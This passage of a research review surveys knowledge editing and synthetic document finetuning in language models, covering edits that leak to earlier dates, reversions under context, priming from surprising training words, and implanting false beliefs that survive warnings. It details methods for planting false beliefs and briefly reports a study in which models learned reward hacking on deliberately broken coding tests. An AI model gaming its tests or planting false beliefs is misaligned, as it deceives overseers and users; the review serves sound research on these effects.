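| Llama-3-8B | None | 1.1 | 1.0 | 48.7 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 47.3 | 35.5 | 60.9 | 20.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 33.6 | 80.6 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | METO | 59.4 | 36.7 | 72.3 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | PRISM | 86.4 | 82.5 | 95.5 | 82.4 |
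| GPT-2 XL | None | 1.5 | 1.2 | 16.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 87.4 | 66.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 90.6 | 67.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 99.4 | 76.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | METO | 48.4 | 4.9 | 50.3 | 15.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | PRISM | 87.5 | 75.6 | 96.1 | 84.1 |

On GPT-2 XL, the standard methods show the same collapse as in AToKe, with the model apparently giving the new answer for both dates. ROME's scores of zero on Llama-3-8B look like model damage, because the model lost the old answers without gaining the new ones. On GPT-J, ROME showed the opposite pattern from GPT-2 XL, scoring 91.8% for the earlier date and 5.7% for the later one. So when two edits share a key, either one can override the other, even with the same method.

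Huang and colleagues call the similarity of the keys a geometric limit that no choice of objective can overcome, but their own results suggest that this claim is too strong. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit got both dates right for 99.8% of the facts, even though it also received the two dates as separate edits. Perhaps the small differences between keys were enough in that case, or the two edits happened to combine into a vector that worked for both dates.

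PRISM did less well on real changes, such as Olivia Chow succeeding John Tory as mayor of Toronto. With PRISM, Llama-3-8B got both dates right for 37.4% of them, compared with 19.4% with AlphaEdit and 2.9% before editing. GRACE scored 93.5% on the exact prompts it had stored, but on paraphrases it scored no better than the unedited model for either date.

A high score for the earlier date doesn't show that the model kept its original knowledge. The unedited Llama-3-8B got 48.7% of the earlier answers in the table right, and PRISM raised this to 95.5% by teaching them to the model again. The tests also include only one earlier answer per fact, so a model edited to name Biden for 2023 and Trump for 2025 might have lost Obama for 2012 without any effect on these scores. The main experiments also specify dates only by year, which can be ambiguous. "Who was mayor in 2023?" has two right answers,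 because Tory left office in February 2023 and Chow took over in July.

Researchers can also study dates by teaching models about events that haven't happened yet. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents a consistent set of fictional events for 2030 to 2035, including elections, typhoons and a World Cup. Ordinary counterfactual edits clash with many linked facts. If an edit moves the United Kingdom to Oceania, for example, it's unclear whether its teams can play in the European football championship. After Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on false edits about closely linked subjects and objects, the model correctly answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts. Future events avoid most of these clashes and would suit tests of whether edits change a model's answers about earlier years, but the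 benchmark's questions test recall and consequences instead.

### Premises and stories

No published study appears to have asked edited models a set of hypothetical or fictional questions about the edited facts. For the Microsoft edit, a test might include "Suppose Bill Gates had founded Microsoft. Who would its founder be?" or a passage from a novel in which Gates starts the company. The right answer to both would be "Bill Gates", and "Steve Jobs" would show that the edit had leaked. It is therefore unknown how often edited facts leak into stories, although the results for dates give some reason to expect that they do.

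Researchers have put similar questions to unedited models. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) used premises such as "If cats were vegetarians" and compared continuations in which cats love cabbages with ones in which they love fish. It also tested whether models used the premise or only word associations, since "vegetarian" makes "cabbages" more likely whatever the rest of the sentence means. A test of edited models would need a similar control.

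*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) comes closest to testing how edited models handle such questions. It measures how much a model relies on a document in the prompt versus its own memory, using facts that nobody edited. Many edits in a row disturbed this balance, and AlphaEdit's good scores on standard locality tests did not guarantee that the balance would stay stable. Following a premise also requires a model to use the prompt over its memory, so the same disturbance could affect hypothetical questions. But a story, unlike such a document, isn't offered as evidence about the real world, so a model could handle one well and the other badly.

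### When the old answer comes back

Text before a question can also make an edited model return to its old answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) gives an example in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct was edited to change the U.S. president. The model then correctly completed "The President of the United States is", but it returned to the old answer when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first. That question sets no date and asserts nothing, so it shouldn't change the answer.

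In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured this with a benchmark called CHED. They placed a short sentence before each of 21,782 edited statements from CounterFact. One edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. The added sentence might mention basketball, or only something linked to it, such as FIBA, basketball's governing body. An edit counts as successful if the model writes the new answer within 50 tokens and never writes the old one.

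The table shows success rates, in per cent, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 edits. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and CoRE is Park and colleagues' own method.

| Method | No text in front | Old answer mentioned | Word linked to old answer | New answer mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 93.6 |
| FT-M | 73.7 | 67.0 | 63.7 | 69.6 |
| EMMET | 94.2 | 78.0 | 90.5 | 95.3 |
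| CoRE | 92.4 | 55.4 | 83.1 | 95.1 |

Mentioning the old answer once roughly halves MEMIT's success rate. But some of these failures aren't true reversions. A model that writes "soccer, after giving up basketball" has used the new fact but fails the test, and mentioning basketball in the prompt makes such replies more likely. The drop from 90.9% to 72.7% is clearer evidence of reversion, because the old answer doesn't appear in the sentence in that case.

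The same sentences do more harm when they come from the user. In a separate test that limited replies to 10 tokens, MEMIT's success rate after a sentence with words linked to the old answer was 86.5% when the sentence was part of the model's own text and 73.9% when it was the user's message. Park and colleagues suspect that training models to follow users makes them attend more closely to what users write.

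In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied whole conversations. They used MEMIT to make 50 successful edits to Llama-2-7B-chat, and had GPT-4 play a user who approached each edited fact through related topics. In 38% of the conversations, the model gave the new answer, then denied it and returned to the old one. In another 22%, it denied the new answer but didn't settle on either. For example, one edit credited Stephen King's novel *Misery* to the biologist Richard Dawkins. Once the conversation turned to Dawkins's profession, the model contradicted itself about the book. With only 50 conversations, the margin of error on the 38% is about 13 points either way.

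In a larger test on CounterFact, Ma and colleagues put Wikipedia text about the subject before the question, with the old answer removed. Accuracy on the edited facts fell from 99.9% to 55.7% with ROME and to 81.2% with MEMIT. When the user expressed doubt about the new answer, accuracy fell to 16.9% with ROME and 24.2% with MEMIT. With IKE, which puts the fact in the prompt, accuracy was still 93.2% with the added text but only 1.3% when the user expressed doubt. One of the doubting messages suggested the old answer, so part of the drop after doubt may come from the ordinary tendency of chat models to agree with the user.

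These edits were false and conflicted with much of what the model had learned, but true updates can produce the same contradictions. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) tested real changes in the world, many of which the models had probably already learned. Edited models asserted the new fact and then denied it in up to 33.7% of cases with WISE and 30.1% with AlphaEdit. With the paper's own method, which also teaches the model why the fact changed, the rate was 0.5%.

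### How one model makes both errors

An edited model can overapply a new fact and also lose it, because the edit doesn't erase the old fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT work by redirecting attention and leave the stored knowledge in place. In the paper's experiment, ROME's edits succeeded less often when a mask shared across many different edits was active during editing. Other researchers had separately linked excessive attention to leaks and to reversions.

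In a simplified picture, the edit pushes the model towards the new answer whenever the subject appears, while other words in the prompt support the old one. The model gives whichever answer has more support. For example, an edit to the presidency might add a fixed push towards "Trump".

| Question | Right answer | Support for "Biden" | Push of 3 | Push of 5 | Push of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
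| Who is the president? | Trump | 2 | Trump | Trump | Trump |
| Who was the president in 2023? | Biden | 4 | Biden | Trump (leak) | Trump (leak) |
| Joe Biden gave a speech. Who is the president now? | Trump | 6 | Biden (reversion) | Biden (reversion) | Trump |

With a push of 5, the model makes both errors. A stronger push removes the reversion but keeps the leak, while a weaker one removes the leak but keeps the reversion. No fixed push gets all three questions right, because the mention of Biden supports the old answer more than the date does, although only the date makes that answer correct. A real model is more complicated, but PRISM's results fit this explanation. PRISM does better because its vector lets the date affect the answer, which changing the strength alone can't do.

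Methods that protect an edit from the surrounding text may therefore make leaks worse. In the CHED results, EMMET was best at preventing a return to the old answer, but its score for neighbouring subjects was 14.7%, against 34.7% for MEMIT and 48.1% for the unedited model. EMMET also badly damaged the model's general abilities, which could account for some of that low score. CoRE searches for a new value that works after several openings, including ones that contain the old answer, and penalises differences between the model's internal states across those openings. Its score for neighbouring subjects was almost the same as MEMIT's. However, an opening such as "In 2023" should change the answer, and Park and colleagues did not test CoRE on dated questions.

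An evaluation that uses only one kind of question can give a useless model a high score. A model that was never edited loses no accuracy on questions about the past, and one that always outputs "Trump" passes every test of the new fact. Averaging the scores on the two kinds of question doesn't solve this. In Huang and colleagues' results, AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL averages about 50% across the two dates but gets both right for only 1.5% of the facts. An evaluation can avoid the problem by counting a fact as correct only when the model answers correctly for both dates.

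The same pairing would work for premises and stories. After the Microsoft edit, one prompt could say that Bill Gates founded Microsoft in a novel and ask who founded it in the novel. The other could say that Gates reviewed the novel and ask who founded Microsoft in reality. A model that answers "Steve Jobs" to both has wrongly applied the edit to the story, and one that answers "Bill Gates" to both may only be repeating a name from the prompt.

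## Does a fact learned from text appear in unrelated answers?

Ordinary training on text can also make a learned fact appear in unrelated answers. After training on one short text that links joy with the colour vermilion, a model may give "vermilion" as the colour of sand. The effect is strongest when the word was surprising in the text, and it weakens on more distant subjects.

Text that a model learns from can affect its later answers in three ways. The model may repeat a word from the text where it doesn't belong, change its answers about whether other claims are true, or answer as though it were in another setting, such as an earlier century. Researchers have measured the first effect in far more detail than the other two.

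### One text at a time

The main study of repeated words is Google DeepMind's *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to produce 1,320 short texts, which they named Outlandish. Each text ends with one of 12 keywords: three colours (mauve, vermilion, purple), three places (Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada), three jobs (nutritionist, electrician, teacher) and three foods (ramen, haggis, spaghetti). Every keyword has 110 texts in 11 styles, which range from plain facts through tall stories and false encyclopedia entries to randomly shuffled words.

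The researchers added each text to a model's training while it was learning either to follow instructions or to predict Wikipedia articles. Each training batch had eight examples, and for 20 batches in a row (40 with Wikipedia), one of them was the Outlandish text. They then tested the model and repeated the procedure separately for the next text, so each full experiment took 1,320 runs.

The vermilion text starts with a false claim about cold air in hurricanes and ends with the claim that people most often associate joy with vermilion. After learning it, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of human skin, sand and polluted water. It wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

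### The priming score

Sun and colleagues call this effect priming, a term from psychology for the way that exposure to one thing influences a person's response to the next. Let x be the keyword, c the part of the text before it, and t a test prompt on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is". Then

priming score = average over all t of [P_after(x | t) / P_before(x | t)]

memorisation score = P_after(x | c) / P_before(x | c),

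where P_before and P_after are the model's probabilities before and after it learns the text. The memorisation score shows how much likelier the keyword has become in its original place, and the priming score shows how much likelier it has become elsewhere.

The probabilities below are invented.

| Prompt | P("vermilion") before | P("vermilion") after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training text, up to its last word | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 9,000 |
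| The color of sand is | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| The color of polluted water is | 0.00002 | 0.004 | 200 |
| The color of human skin is | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 30 |

The memorisation score is 9,000 and the priming score is (1,000 + 200 + 30) / 3 = 410. Most of the priming score comes from the sand prompt, where the word was least likely before training. Dividing the average probability after training by the average before training would give only 131.

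Even with a score of 410, "vermilion" has an average probability of under 0.6% on the three test prompts, so only about one answer in 176 would begin with it. A more common word that rose from 5% to 50% would score only 10, but users would see it in half of the answers. Priming scores are therefore not comparable with the overfit rates of edited models. Sun and colleagues did check that the model uses keywords with higher scores more often when it writes freely.

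### Surprising words prime more

Sun and colleagues wanted to predict priming before training. They compared eight simple measurements of each text, including its length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor was the keyword's probability in its original place, P_before(x | c). Texts caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little when it was higher. The pattern held for two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, an instruction-tuned version of it, Gemma-2B and Llama-7B.

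This prediction doesn't depend on whether the text is true. A true sentence with an unexpected last word could in principle cause more priming than a false sentence with a predictable one.

The relationship between how surprising a keyword is and how much priming it causes also appears among texts that share a keyword, so it is not just an artefact of rare words. "Vermilion" is unlikely after almost any prompt, which gives its ratios more room to grow than those of "purple". But the 110 vermilion texts have the same test prompts and starting probabilities, so differences between them must come from what the model learned. Rewriting a text to make its keyword less surprising also reduced priming, which is some evidence that the relationship is causal.

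The relationship was already clear after three insertions of a text, even when the researchers inserted it only once every 20 batches. When they trained models on two texts with different themes at once, each text caused about as much priming as it did alone.

### Is priming a side effect of memorising?

A surprising word requires a bigger change to the model, and some of that change may carry over to other prompts. To raise a word's probability to 50%, training must add 11.5 to its log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], if the probability starts at one in 100,000, but only 2.2 if it starts at one in ten. If half of that increase carried over to the sand prompt, the odds of the word there would rise about 316-fold in the first case and threefold in the second.

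Sun and colleagues tested whether priming follows memorisation by tracking both scores over the first five training steps. The two rose together in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. The instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2 also differed significantly from the original despite having the same architecture, so a model's earlier training seems to matter. The carry-over explanation may be right for PaLM 2, but it can't be right for all models. Sun and colleagues say they still don't understand the mechanism.

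### How unrelated are the answers?

The vermilion text and the sand prompt are both about the colour of something. In knowledge-editing terms, they have different subjects but much the same relation, and fine-tuned models also leaked heavily on questions of that kind. When Sun and colleagues tested prompts on a different theme from the text, such as countries or jobs after a text about a colour, priming was much weaker but did not disappear.

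The keyword's initial probability predicted how far the word would spread much less well when the text was put in the prompt instead of being used for training. A weak relationship remained for some keywords, such as "electrician".

The tested models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the threshold of one in a thousand may not hold for current ones. The text also made up an eighth of each batch that contained it. Large training runs use much bigger batches, in which a single text has less influence on each update. When the researchers trained on 100 statements from CounterFact in the same way, the statements produced a narrower range of priming than the Outlandish texts. Standard test facts may therefore be a poor guide to how much priming free text can cause.

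### Made-up facts that last

An earlier experiment found priming with longer false texts. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) wrote five paragraphs that contradict common knowledge, each with four to six out-of-place keywords, and reworded each one 200 times. They also called this set Outlandish, but it is a separate, much smaller collection. Most of their experiments used a PaLM model with 8 billion parameters.

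One training paragraph dated the appearance of mammals to 79 million years ago. After training, the model also used 79 for the running speed of mammals, the distance they travelled and their DNA content. Training on a "mundane" version, which used the same keywords in sensible sentences, caused significantly less priming, as did training on a version with the words in random order.

The model also retained the false paragraphs much longer than the mundane and jumbled versions. It still recalled keywords from the false paragraphs after 10,000 further training steps without seeing them again, and it recalled some of them even when it had seen the paragraphs only ten times.

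The result for jumbled text doesn't fit well with the idea that surprise alone causes priming, since a keyword in a random string of words should be at least as surprising as one in a false sentence. Perhaps a surprising word appears in unrelated answers only if the rest of the text makes enough sense for the model to associate the word with something. This is little more than a guess, because the comparison used only five facts and three test prompts.

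### A topic that keeps coming up

Document training repeats one claim across tens of thousands of texts, so the model has many more chances to learn to bring up the topic in unrelated answers. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained this way mentioned the implanted topic without being asked. One false claim they implanted was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and won unanimous approval. When a user asked what to consider before choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model offered Relyvrio as an example. When a user asked for help with committee scenes in a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model wrote a character reviewing the Relyvrio results.

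Slocum and colleagues counted any mention of the topic, whether or not it repeated the false claim. Their test therefore measures how prominent the topic has become, so a mention isn't necessarily a leak. They also told each model that it had recently learned something false and asked what that was. The models sometimes named the implanted topic, but did so about as often when told that the new information was true. They therefore seem to have identified the topic by its prominence rather than by detecting that the claim was suspect. Mixing ordinary web text into the training made unprompted mentions less common.

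This prominence is visible inside the model even on text that has nothing to do with the training topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts and recorded the activations h in the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. For each position they calculated

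δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original).

δ contained more information about the subject of the fine-tuning than it should have if the fine-tuning had affected only that subject. When the researchers translated δ into its 20 most closely associated tokens, 20% to 80% were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. They also added a scaled-up δ to the activations while the model was writing. When a model trained on false baking advice was then asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cake-baking method.

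The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 20 of them trained on documents about false facts. They asked a GPT-5 agent to work out what each model had learned. The agent found the broad topic in 91% of cases when it had the activation differences and could ask the model five questions, but in only 39% when it could ask 50 questions without the activation differences. Much of the trace in the activations therefore does not appear in ordinary conversation, and finding one does not mean that the model will give wrong answers.

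Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. All the training documents share a topic, so a constant push towards that topic helps the model predict every one of them. To test this, they removed the push from the fine-tuned model by replacing its activations with

P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖².

This restores the original model's value in the direction of δ and changes nothing else. All three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting unrelated web text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse, but random replacements also harmed that model, so its result is hard to interpret.

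Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The finding therefore applies mainly to fine-tuning on a single subject. Adding a few new facts to a large and varied training set should have a much weaker effect.

### Does the belief spread?

A model can mention cakes too often without changing its mind about anything else. To look for changed beliefs, the online research post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes, which estimate from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. For a statement with activations a, the probe calculates

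p = σ(w · a), where w = average activation on true statements − average activation on false ones,

and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The experiments used document training to implant three falsehoods in Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The falsehoods were a set of wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location. For each falsehood, the author prepared 20 statements that would be more likely if it were true, along with their negations. For instance, if there is a new dwarf planet, schools are more likely to have updated their science curricula. Another 20 statements were unrelated to the falsehood, such as one about how long sloths can hold their breath.

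The table shows how far the probe's estimates moved, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Implanted claim | Model | The claim itself | Statements it makes likelier | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cake baking | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
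| Mathematics | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

If a trained belief spread sensibly, the probe's scores would rise for related statements and fall for their negations. Both models show this pattern clearly only for the mathematics claim. After the cake training, the 8B model's score for the claim itself changed a lot, but its scores for connected statements hardly changed. The dwarf planet claim is a poor test because its score was high before training, at 0.94 in the 3B model and 0.85 in the 8B model.

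The related statements fall within the false claim's scope, so only shifts in the unrelated ones count as overgeneralisation. The unrelated statements shifted in the 3B model but stayed largely stable in the 8B model, which was also less consistent in drawing conclusions from the claim. Two models and 20 statements per group are too few to establish a trend with model size.

The post also reports that training on falsehoods does more general harm by blurring the difference between true and false statements on other subjects. In the 8B model, the gap between the probe's average estimates for plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to 0.78 after training on the cake falsehoods, 0.73 after the dwarf planet claim and 0.67 after the mathematics claim. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on genuine mathematics problems lowered it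 to 0.75, a bigger drop than the cake falsehoods caused. The effect may therefore come partly from unfamiliar material rather than from falsehood alone.

### Answering from another century

Training can also make a model answer as if it were in a different situation. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (December 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that training on outdated bird names led a model to respond as if it were in the 19th century, as described in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026).

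This differs from the vermilion case because no word from the training text has to reappear. If a model trained on old bird names says that the year is 1890, a plausible explanation is that old names are typical of old books, and the model now writes more like someone who would have used them. It has not copied the date from a list of birds, and it need not have inferred it from any stated fact.

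Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues provide some evidence that such effects occur across models. They used automated searches to find training sets of about 150 questions and answers each that made Qwen3-1.7B behave as if it lived in the 19th century. When they trained five other models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same data, 85% of these sets produced a significant increase in this behaviour in all five. However, the increases in their wider collection were often modest, and some training sets did not produce the effect again when the researchers repeated the training. Betley and colleagues had seen similar instability.

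Researchers who check only for the edited answer would probably mistake this kind of change for damage to the model. For example, a model that answers as if it were 1890 might say that the president of the United States is Benjamin Harrison, which is neither the edited answer nor the one it replaced. Asking several questions about the period would help distinguish the two, because a damaged model should make scattered mistakes, while a model with a changed setting should give wrong answers that fit the same date.

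## Do models keep the warning when a training text says its claim is false?

When a training text states a claim and warns that it is false, models mostly learn the claim and lose the warning. In *Negation Neglect* (May 2026), Mayne and colleagues trained language models on texts that presented fabricated claims and called them false. The measured rate of belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Texts without warnings raised it to 92.4%, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase.

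Models lose the warning during training, although they recognise that the claims are false when the same texts are in the prompt. Labelling the claims as fiction didn't stop models from learning them as fact either. Putting the negation inside the claim itself did work. In the running example, a model would mostly learn "Steve Jobs did not found Microsoft" correctly, but would learn the false claim if the text said that Jobs founded Microsoft and denied it in a separate sentence.

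When a model's weights are edited directly, even a negation inside the claim doesn't stop it from learning the denied answer. Models edited with MEMIT on negated facts from CounterFact mostly gave the answer those facts denied.

### How documents implant a claim

Slocum and colleagues use a language model to make synthetic documents from a description of an invented world. The model lists kinds of document that might exist there, such as news articles and textbooks, generates specific ideas for each kind, then writes and revises the documents. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs roughly $80 per claim. The researchers add 40,000 ordinary web texts and train a chat model to predict all of it, token by token. The training contains no questions about the claim.

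Models usually began to adopt a claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Variety also mattered. A model trained on 40,000 rewordings of the original description, rather than on more varied documents, repeated the claim about as readily when asked directly but used it much less when reasoning about related matters.

Whether the model then believes the claim depends partly on how belief is defined. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, an Alignment Forum post, calls measurement the core problem, because models have "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs that could be looked up. Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth by testing whether the model uses the claim in distantly related reasoning, whether it keeps the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activations for the claim resemble those for genuine knowledge.

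They tested 24 false claims, each in its own copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and sorted the claims into four groups by plausibility. The last two columns of the table show how document-trained models did when challenged and on a strict test of their activations. The activation test used a smaller model.

| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly kept | Missed every claim |
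| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly kept | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly kept | Detected |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often abandoned | Detected |

The researchers tested distant reasoning with tasks that depended on a claim without mentioning it. A model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F might have to make estimates, write code for a smart oven or describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen. In one challenge, a system prompt told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Document-trained models often argued back, citing details from the invented world.

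Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers had Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and check its knowledge for contradictions, but it switched between the false claim and the true one in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. One trace included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still ended with 450°F as the answer.

Prompted models gave up their claims more easily, even though the researchers had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the best one. AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly everything, partly because the claims were hard to write as a subject, a relation and an object. For instance, a sentence about a Kansas amendment passing by 52% to 48% needs enough context to identify the amendment, but extra words blur the representation that AlphaEdit edits. Adding more rewordings of each fact didn't help.

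In the activation tests, ordinary truth probes, trained on general knowledge, classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, after both prompting and document training. For the strict probe, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in Llama 3.1 8B, trained the probe to separate true from false on all subjects but one, and tested it on the remaining subject. It identified all the subtle and egregious falsehoods. But the probe seems to have relied partly on how "normal" a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words for surprise, so this result doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the false claims.

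### Beliefs that pass the tests

A model can treat the same claim as true in one task and false in another. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text about the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

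In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, report that their models recalled implanted facts when asked directly but often ignored them in tasks where the facts should have mattered. Putting prompts from the later task in front of the training documents helped most, although it made some models worse at chatting. These are informal notes rather than a controlled comparison, but they show that training can also make a model apply a fact too narrowly.

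Belief depth also does not predict how a model will learn from later training. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training tests to earn reward without doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start misbehaving in unrelated situations. One simple remedy from earlier research is to state in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny examined whether a model could learn this from documents beforehand.

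Researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. By the usual measures, the model had adopted this belief. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of examples of its own hacking. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could succeed only by cheating.

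The model misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents. On a misalignment score combining ten components, four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The difference remained when Jose and Stastny left out the one test on which the documents alone had raised misalignment. The instruction in the prompt did prevent the spread.

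When Jose and Stastny wrote documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that learned to hack also adopted those views. They conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and other bad behaviour. In both experiments the models appeared to have accepted what the documents said, so the belief tests couldn't show whether the documents would steer later learning.

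### A warning on every document

Slocum and colleagues had already tested warnings in an appendix to their 2025 study. They began every training document with a sentence describing it as a synthetic document "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false." In a second version, they also summarised the invented world and specified which parts were untrue. In a third, they attributed the text to a made-up country called Makebelievistan.

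None of these warnings had much effect, except on egregious claims. Yet when the researchers showed the model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it found the disclaimer and said the documents were false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model may not use this ability during training, or that it may recognise the falsehood and absorb the claim anyway.

Other signs of unreliability made little difference either. The original Llama model rated the documents for most claims as obviously machine-written, but still learned from them. Replacing invented experts and institutions with real ones, or removing them all, did not change how strongly the model believed the claim. When the researchers first trained the model on a description of document training, the implanted claims were just as strong.

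A warning did work when it told the model to pretend that the false facts were true. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on chats instead of documents, and began each chat with a system prompt that listed the false facts and gave this instruction. When they removed the system prompt after training, the model no longer gave the false answers. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents eliminated belief in the egregious claims but only weakened belief in the others. A plain notice of falsehood in the chats, without the instruction to pretend, again helped only with egregious claims. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the instruction makes the model learn the false facts as part of a role, which it can drop afterwards, but they didn't test this directly.

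Some informal evidence suggests that a natural framing might work better than a blunt denial. In one experiment discussed online, which tested a single claim, naming a known fiction author as the source or quoting an expert who rejected the claim reduced belief much more than stating that the document was false. But a reader objected that the model might have learned to disbelieve that particular claim, and the experimenter agreed that this and differences in phrasing explained most of the result.

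### Why the condition can drop out

The training objective helps to explain why a model might learn the claim without its warning. Suppose that a document begins with a warning w and continues with the tokens d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, which describe the claim as true. Training on those tokens reduces

−Σ log P(dᵢ | w, d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁).

Every term in the training loss is computed with the warning in context, so the loss does not determine how the model should answer a user's later question, which comes without the warning. The model could learn that texts with such a warning go on to assert a false claim, or it could learn to treat the claim as true everywhere. Either would make the document's words more likely.

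Knowledge edits have the same identifiability problem. The results suggest that ordinary training on documents favours the simpler solution, in which the claim is just true. (Training on the words of the warning as well adds some terms to the sum, but still no example of a question answered without the warning.)

The same argument explains the exceptions. When the text is in the prompt, the warning is still there as the model answers. When the negation is inside the claim, the model learns to predict a denial and never trains on the affirmative sentence. The argument doesn't explain why an instruction to pretend works better in chats than in documents, so the format must matter in some other way.

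A condition stated in a training text, such as "this is false" or "this is fiction", therefore may not limit where the model later uses the fact. A date might also fail to limit it, since edited models often apply a new fact to earlier years even when the edit includes the years. The experiments with warnings didn't test dates.

### Losing the line between real and invented

Document training can also make a model worse at recognising what is fictional on subjects that the documents never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call this reality drift in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. Synthetic documents often contain invented companies and people that the model is meant to treat as real, so the researchers checked whether it then treated other invented names as real too.

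Researchers gave models prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. The training documents described four hidden habits of an AI model, such as promoting itself. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real, and afterwards it gave 53%. The figure for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%.

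The next table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the probability of "real" for real names and for the others. A model that always told them apart would score 100.

| Model | Compared with real names | Before | After document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Made-up names | 87.4 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Names from well-known fiction | 84.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Made-up names | 78.0 | 22.6 |
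| Llama-3.3-70B | Names from well-known fiction | 86.5 | 50.3 |

Probes of the models' activations also found a narrower gap, but mainly because the estimates for real names fell. In Qwen3-14B, the probe's average estimate fell from 76% to 60% for real names and rose only from 45% to 50% for made-up ones. The model may therefore have become less certain in general, and the large shifts in its answers may partly reflect a new tendency to answer "real".

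Nutter and colleagues attribute the drift to training the model on documents after it has become a chat assistant. When they trained the base model instead and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model, the gap shrank much less. Starting each document with a masked tag, which Slocum and colleagues use to stop models bringing up an implanted topic too often, also removed much of the drift, but it weakened the trained habits.

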